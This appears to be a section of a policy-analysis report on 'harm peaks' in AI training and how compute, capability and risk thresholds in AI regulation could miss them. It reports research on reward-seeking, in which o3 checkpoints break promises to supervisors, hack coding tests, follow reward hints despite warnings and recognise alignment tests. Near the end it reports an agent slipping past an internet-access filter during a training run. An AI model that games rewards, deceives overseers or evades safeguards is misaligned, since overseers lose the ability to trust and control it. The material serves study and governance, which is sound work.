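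Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, all from before any safety training. They changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, because a model might disbelieve a statement about the grader in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

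Each comparison used two copies of a checkpoint, fine-tuned to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, each favours the style it believes the grader prefers, and the size of the resulting difference in their code measures reward-seeking. Testing three features of coding style, six pairings of authorities (such as grader and users) and both directions of belief took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

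Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence increased between the early and late checkpoints, whether it was paired against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of runs, out of about 300 in each case, in which the model broke its promise:

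| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both rows, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Between the early and late checkpoints, promise-breaking fell by more than half among copies that expected a reward for honesty, and more than doubled among those that expected a reward for finishing. A developer whose tests all looked like tests of honesty might see only the decrease. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one on a second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports.

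On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. The widening gap between the two beliefs is therefore firmer evidence than any single percentage.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained to hack coding tests. On short Python tasks, this training increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method worked less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users, because that model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

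The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and four checkpoints can't rule out a later fall. A fall in this measure would also be hard to interpret. The researchers refined the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a low reading could mean either that reward-seeking had declined or that the model had not adopted the new beliefs.

Penalising detected misbehaviour can reduce how much is detected without reducing how much occurs. Højmark and colleagues also raise this risk in a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

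### An apparent peak in a toy environment

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post from the same line of research, contains an example of a hump that needs careful reading. The model receives an instruction to output one number and a stray hint that a different number will earn a higher reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that follow the hint. It rose between the early and late checkpoints of capabilities training, then fell in the o3 model that OpenAI released.

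Those three points form a peak when plotted in order, but the released model had gone through safety training after the late checkpoint, so the fall doesn't show what more pressure of the same kind would do. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes a separate experiment in its discussion, in which reasoning about reward increased when researchers gave further capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, though they did not study this in depth.

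It is disputed whether safety training removed the tendency or only masked it. One commenter argued that OpenAI probably hadn't trained on this kind of puzzle, so the improvement was probably mostly genuine. Another participant replied that the released model still hacked rewards in real use, and behaved better partly because it recognised alignment tests. At the late checkpoint, the model still sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

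Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether a harm peak is real or a measurement artefact. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Researchers at OpenAI sometimes found it hard to tell whether a model late in capabilities training thought it was in a test, even after reading its reasoning.

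### A checklist for any claimed peak

- Does the vertical axis show harm itself, or is it lower quality, prediction error or a difference from a moving baseline?
- Are there at least two levels of pressure on each side of the peak, on a measure that the researchers chose in advance?
- Did anything besides pressure change before the fall, such as the model family or a round of safety training?
- How many independent training runs are there at each level, and does the peak survive in fresh ones?
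- Are the rise and the fall each significant? A significant quadratic term isn't enough.
- Did anyone check actual outcomes, or a sample of the outputs that the monitor passed, at the highest level of pressure?
- Can the model still do ordinary tasks coherently after the fall?

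## What does a harm peak do to rules that use thresholds?

If harm peaks at a moderate level of compute or capability, a rule with a single threshold above the peak can exempt the most harmful systems while covering less harmful ones. Most AI rules of this kind apply extra duties to every system above a certain amount of training compute or level of capability, because regulators expect systems below that point to be less dangerous. A limit on harm itself avoids this problem because it applies equally on both sides of the peak, but harm is much harder to measure than compute.

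### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three measures that a threshold can use:

- **Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, so they would use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.
- **Capability** is what a model can do, such as giving workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. They see capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures.
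- **Risk** combines the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

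The best-known rules set thresholds on compute or capability. They include the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) and the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Rule | Threshold | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The provider must evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers report on new models and serious incidents, and large ones also publish a safety framework |
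| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | "High" and "Critical" capability in areas such as cybersecurity | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons | Stronger safeguards |

Anthropic's policy has become less automatic. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge and relies more on risk reports and safety roadmaps.

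The EU's rule is more flexible than the table suggests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, exceeding 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must update the threshold when necessary. The provider of a model above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Because that argument is about capabilities, a modestly capable model that misbehaves often could escape the duties.

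The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The July 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The US federal government also had a reporting threshold, at 10²⁶ operations, until it revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

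### Applying a cut-off to the harm curve

The single-bump harm curve worked out earlier for best-of-n sampling shows how a cut-off can go wrong. Expected harm is 0.23 at one draw, peaks at 0.68 at about ten, and falls to 0.03 at a thousand. Suppose a regulator tolerates expected harm of up to 0.5. Only the 26 settings from 4 to 29 draws are then unacceptable. Among settings from 1 to 1,000 draws, the possible rules compare as follows:

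| Settings that the rule covers | Unacceptable settings covered (of 26) | Acceptable settings covered (of 974) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 draws or more | 0 | 971 |
| 10 draws or more | 20 | 971 |
| 4 draws or more | 26 | 971 |
| 4 to 29 draws only | 26 | 0 |

A threshold at 30 draws misses every dangerous setting. A threshold at 4 covers them all, but it also burdens everyone who uses 30 draws or more. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 4 adds only dangerous settings, so a regulator limited to a one-sided threshold should prefer the lower one. How many systems each rule would burden depends on which settings developers use.

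Testing can miss the peak as well. Expected harm is 0.23 at 1 draw and 0.22 at 100. A regulator who tested only those two settings and drew a straight line between them would predict about 0.23 at ten draws, a third of the true figure. Three tests can also miss the peak. Expected harm is just under 0.50 at both 3 and 30 draws and 0.08 at 300, so all three settings pass.

The spacing of the tests matters more than their number. The unacceptable range starts just above 3 draws and ends just below 30, so tests at 1, 4, 16 and 64 draws would land in it twice. Anthropic's original 2023 policy similarly called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

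Passing a test at high pressure also doesn't show that earlier versions were safe, since expected harm is far higher at 10 draws than at 1,000. A one-sided threshold therefore fails if it is set above the peak, if regulators interpolate between tests at widely spaced pressures, or if they exempt earlier versions because a later one passed.

The same problem affects how Koessler and colleagues derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. They decide how much risk is tolerable, model how capabilities lead to harm, and find the capabilities at which risk would become unacceptable. If risk rises steadily with capability, this gives a single threshold. If risk peaks, it crosses the tolerated level twice, as it does here at about 3 and 30 draws, and the method gives a range.

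None of the legal thresholds above uses the number of draws, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly. Best-of-n sampling at deployment adds no training compute. Reinforcement learning counts towards the thresholds in the EU and California, but may add little. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of. The share has probably grown since.

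Suppose the main run uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning adds up to 1%. Every version of the model, from lightly to heavily optimised, then uses between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. If the main run uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations instead, every version is below the threshold. The compute threshold therefore can't distinguish the version at a harm peak from the others, and finding it depends on the tests that follow.

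### Is training compute a good first filter?

The case for compute thresholds is strongest if they only decide which models get a closer look, which is the role Heim and Koessler argue for. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost. By their 2024 estimate, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a threshold in that range exempts most small companies and universities. Once a model exceeds the threshold, evaluations of its capabilities should determine which safeguards it needs.

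They accept that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually means lower prediction error, lower error usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.9, and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.73.

Heim and Koessler also mention a way for harm to fall as models improve. More capable models can do more damage, and people use them for more important things. But more capable models may also be more accurate and harder to trick, which would reduce the risk of failures. In 2024 they thought there was too little data to know which effect was larger.

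A one-sided threshold makes most sense for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers already has the intent, so the risk depends mostly on whether the model can help, and that ability generally grows with compute. The model's refusals matter too, but a determined user may get around them. For accidents and unprompted misbehaviour, the model's own propensity to cause harm matters much more. The comparisons across model sizes showed that harm can rise, fall or peak as capability increases, depending on the task.

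Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods can make up for a lack of compute. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also points out that no policy justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over other numbers, and that some harms, such as toxic text, already grow with size in models far below either threshold.

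Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reads Hooker as saying that risk isn't a monotonic function of compute, but Hooker's examples are weak evidence for a harm peak. When a small recent model beats a large old one, the same capability now takes less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. Toxic text that increases with model size is a rising trend rather than a peak. Whether compute measures capability well is also a separate question from whether harm peaks, since even a perfect measure of capability would make a poor threshold if harm peaked at middling capability.

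Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose. Current laws mostly use them to trigger reporting and testing, and a crude filter is acceptable if the tests that follow are good. This is a fair answer to her main criticism, but it relies entirely on the tests, and their advice on testing would be risky if harm peaks. They suggest repeating capability evaluations periodically and for each new model family, and say that minor variations of a model may not need a fresh evaluation. This seems reasonable for capability, but not for propensity, because an extra round of reinforcement learning could count as a minor variation and still move a model from the safe part of the harm curve to its peak.

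Hooker instead proposes a threshold that moves each year to a fixed percentile of newly released models, combined with an index of several risk measures. The moving percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would still cover only models above a cutoff. If it covered the top tenth, it would exempt mid-capability models. The index would do better if it included how often a model misbehaves.

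There is pressure to raise the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶.

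On those forecasts, raising the threshold would exempt 84 of the 165 models. If risk rises with compute, these are the least risky, and the regulator's time is better spent on the rest. But if mid-capability models are the most hazardous on some important task, the change could exempt the models that most need scrutiny. The evidence for such peaks is too narrow to settle the question, but it justifies testing a sample of the 84 before exempting them all.

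### When the deployer applies the pressure

Training thresholds also miss pressure applied after training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares EU, US and UK instruments and finds that none attaches duties to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. In one example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that can sample repeatedly or reason for longer.

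With a harm peak, expected harm depends on the number of draws, and the person who chooses that number may not be the person who tested the model. A developer could test single answers and find expected harm of 0.23, and a customer could then build a product that picks the best of ten answers, with expected harm of 0.68. The model and its training compute are the same in both cases. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers adding inference to the thresholds, but notes that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

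A rule could require tests across the range of settings that customers can use, or it could limit that range. A company that runs the model on its own servers could enforce such a limit. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial use, but this readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation. Anyone who can download a model can draw as many answers as they like, regardless of the limit.

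### Harm before release

Models can also cause harm before release. According to the Press Trust of India's account of a report by OpenAI, an agent in one of the company's training runs got past a filter on internet access on 20 September 2026 and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. A test just before release would have come too late, because the agent already had access to tools during training.

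The incident shows that an intermediate version can act on the outside world, so its propensities matter even if the final version turns out to be safe. It doesn't show that harm peaks in mid-training, because that would require comparing rates of such behaviour from earlier and later in the run, under the same controls.

The harm curve gives a rough idea of how long a run might spend near a peak. Suppose a run starts at the equivalent of one draw and ends at the equivalent of 1,000, a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, and that harm depends on KL divergence as it does in best-of-n. Expected harm is above 0.5 between 0.44 and 2.42 nats. The run spends 34% of its time in that range if KL divergence grows steadily, and 37% if it grows with the square of the number of steps. Expected harm is 0.23 at the start and 0.03 at the end, so tests at those two points would both pass. Real training needn't follow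 the best-of-n curve, so these figures only illustrate how much of a run could have high expected harm between two passing tests.

Existing rules cover part of this gap. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it has been met, which can be before development ends. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations reaches the EU's threshold when it is a fifth complete. The code of practice also calls for lighter tests at suitable points throughout development and a full risk assessment just before release, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

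The lighter tests could find a harm peak if they measured misbehaviour. Capability tests alone could miss it, because capabilities may improve steadily while misbehaviour rises and then falls. A company safety framework on the website of METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets trigger points for tests throughout development and deployment. It bases its risk tiers on capabilities, but also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

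OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting, and engineers have long used them in industries such as nuclear power. If harm might peak during a training run, the developer would have to show either that misbehaviour stays low throughout or that the controls would contain the model even at its worst. Good results for the starting model and forecasts for the finished one wouldn't be enough, because the peak could fall between them.

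The second argument is usually easier to make in advance, because nobody can test a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet. A developer could keep the model off the internet until it had tested the latest checkpoint, and require a new argument if the training tasks or tools changed. This would slow training, and the argument could fail if the model learned to get past the controls. One such control failed in the September incident.

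### How regulators handle chemicals with this problem

Toxicologists have dealt with non-monotonic responses for longer than AI regulators have. In a standard assessment, they give animals several doses of a chemical, find the highest dose with no observed harm, and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100, to set a limit for people. The method only works if smaller doses are safer, but some chemicals that act on hormone receptors seem to have effects at low doses that weaken or disappear at higher ones.

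The standard method could pick the worst setting if applied to the harm curve. If assessors tested only 300 and 1,000 draws, they would find expected harm of 0.08 and 0.03 and treat 1,000 as a safe dose. If they then divided by 100 for extra safety, they would set the limit at 10 draws, where expected harm is 0.68.

In a 2021 opinion, the European Food Safety Authority's Scientific Committee confirmed non-monotonic dose responses in certain studies and considered them particularly relevant to effects that work through receptors. The committee proposed an approach for cases where the data appear non-monotonic and applied it to bisphenol A and DEHP, two chemicals used in plastics. It also called for internationally agreed guidance, but didn't conclude that assessors should abandon dose limits.

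AI regulators could take the same case-by-case approach. An apparent peak would prompt more tests at nearby settings and a search for a mechanism, such as harmless answers that outscore the harmful ones. One odd measurement would be a poor basis for a general rule unless the result was repeated or a mechanism explained it.

The comparison with chemicals is imperfect. People take in different amounts of a chemical from food, water and packaging, so every dose below the legal limit has to be safe. An AI developer can choose one setting and fix it, so a rule could permit high pressure while forbidding moderate pressure. But an AI system might behave better when it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with a chemical such as bisphenol A.

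### Bands, checkpoint tests and limits on harm

A band, which is a rule with both a lower and an upper limit, would fit the invented harm curve exactly if it covered only 4 to 29 draws. But the regulator would need to know where harm rises and falls, which would differ between tasks and models. A band that is right for one coding model could exempt the most harmful settings of another.

Bands also give developers a reason to push past the upper limit. A developer at 20 draws could comply by going down to 3 or up to 30. Going down lowers the average proxy rank of the chosen answer from 0.95 to 0.75, while going up raises it to 0.97, so most developers would go up. That is fine if harm keeps falling, but in the earlier two-bump example, expected harm rises again to 0.71 at 1,000 draws, so a developer who went well above the band to be safe could reach the second peak.

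A rule based on compute would create an even worse incentive. Suppose it imposed duties only between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and a company planned a run of 5 × 10²⁵. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the run would cost $35 million, and doubling it to escape the band would cost another $35 million. If the duties cost more than the extra $35 million, the company would save money by training a larger and probably more capable model that faced no duties.

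Existing proposals with two compute thresholds avoid this problem because they get stricter as compute rises. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Some require licensing or monitoring above a lower limit, set between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations, and forbid training above a higher limit, set between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a hard ceiling on compute because tests for dangerous capabilities could miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The ceiling is meant to stop anyone from building models capable of catastrophe. If harm peaked just below the ceiling, it would keep developers in the worst range, much as a ceiling of 10 draws would on the harm curve. But if the capability for catastrophe rises with compute, a peak in everyday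 misbehaviour at lower compute is a weak reason to remove the ceiling.

In a safer version of the band, the extra duties would start below the suspected peak and continue at every level above it until tests of the system the developer plans to use showed low harm at its actual setting. The EU's procedure for contesting a classification could work this way if providers also had to give evidence about propensity.

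Testing at intermediate checkpoints requires less knowledge of the curve than setting bands does. In the training example above, the dangerous range covered at least a third of the run, so testing at every quarter of the run would have put at least one test inside it. A narrower peak would require more tests, and rare harms would require many trials at each one, as the earlier sample-size calculations showed. Developers could start with a few cheap tests and add more wherever the results changed quickly. They could also keep the checkpoints so that they or an outside auditor could later test the ones they had skipped.

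A direct limit on measured harm works for a curve of any shape. The regulator sets the tolerance, which applies whether a system exceeds it because of too much pressure or too little. Some industries use two such limits. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators may have to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because this band is defined by risk, an operator can leave it only by becoming safer or shutting down.

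Trustworthy risk estimates are hard to produce. Showing with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs with no harm, and the result applies only to the tasks tested. Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. The easiest way to get a low estimate could be to train the model against the test that produces it, which would repeat the proxy problem in regulation.

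Measured harm therefore works best as a limit on frequent, checkable misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests or making unauthorised changes, while capability thresholds cover rare catastrophes. A system would have to satisfy both.

A threshold based on misbehaviour would be harder for outsiders to verify than one based on compute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that criticises the Act for resting its most demanding duties on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. A cloud provider's records can confirm roughly how much compute a company used, but no outside records show how often a checkpoint misbehaved halfway through training, so inspectors would need access to the checkpoint itself.
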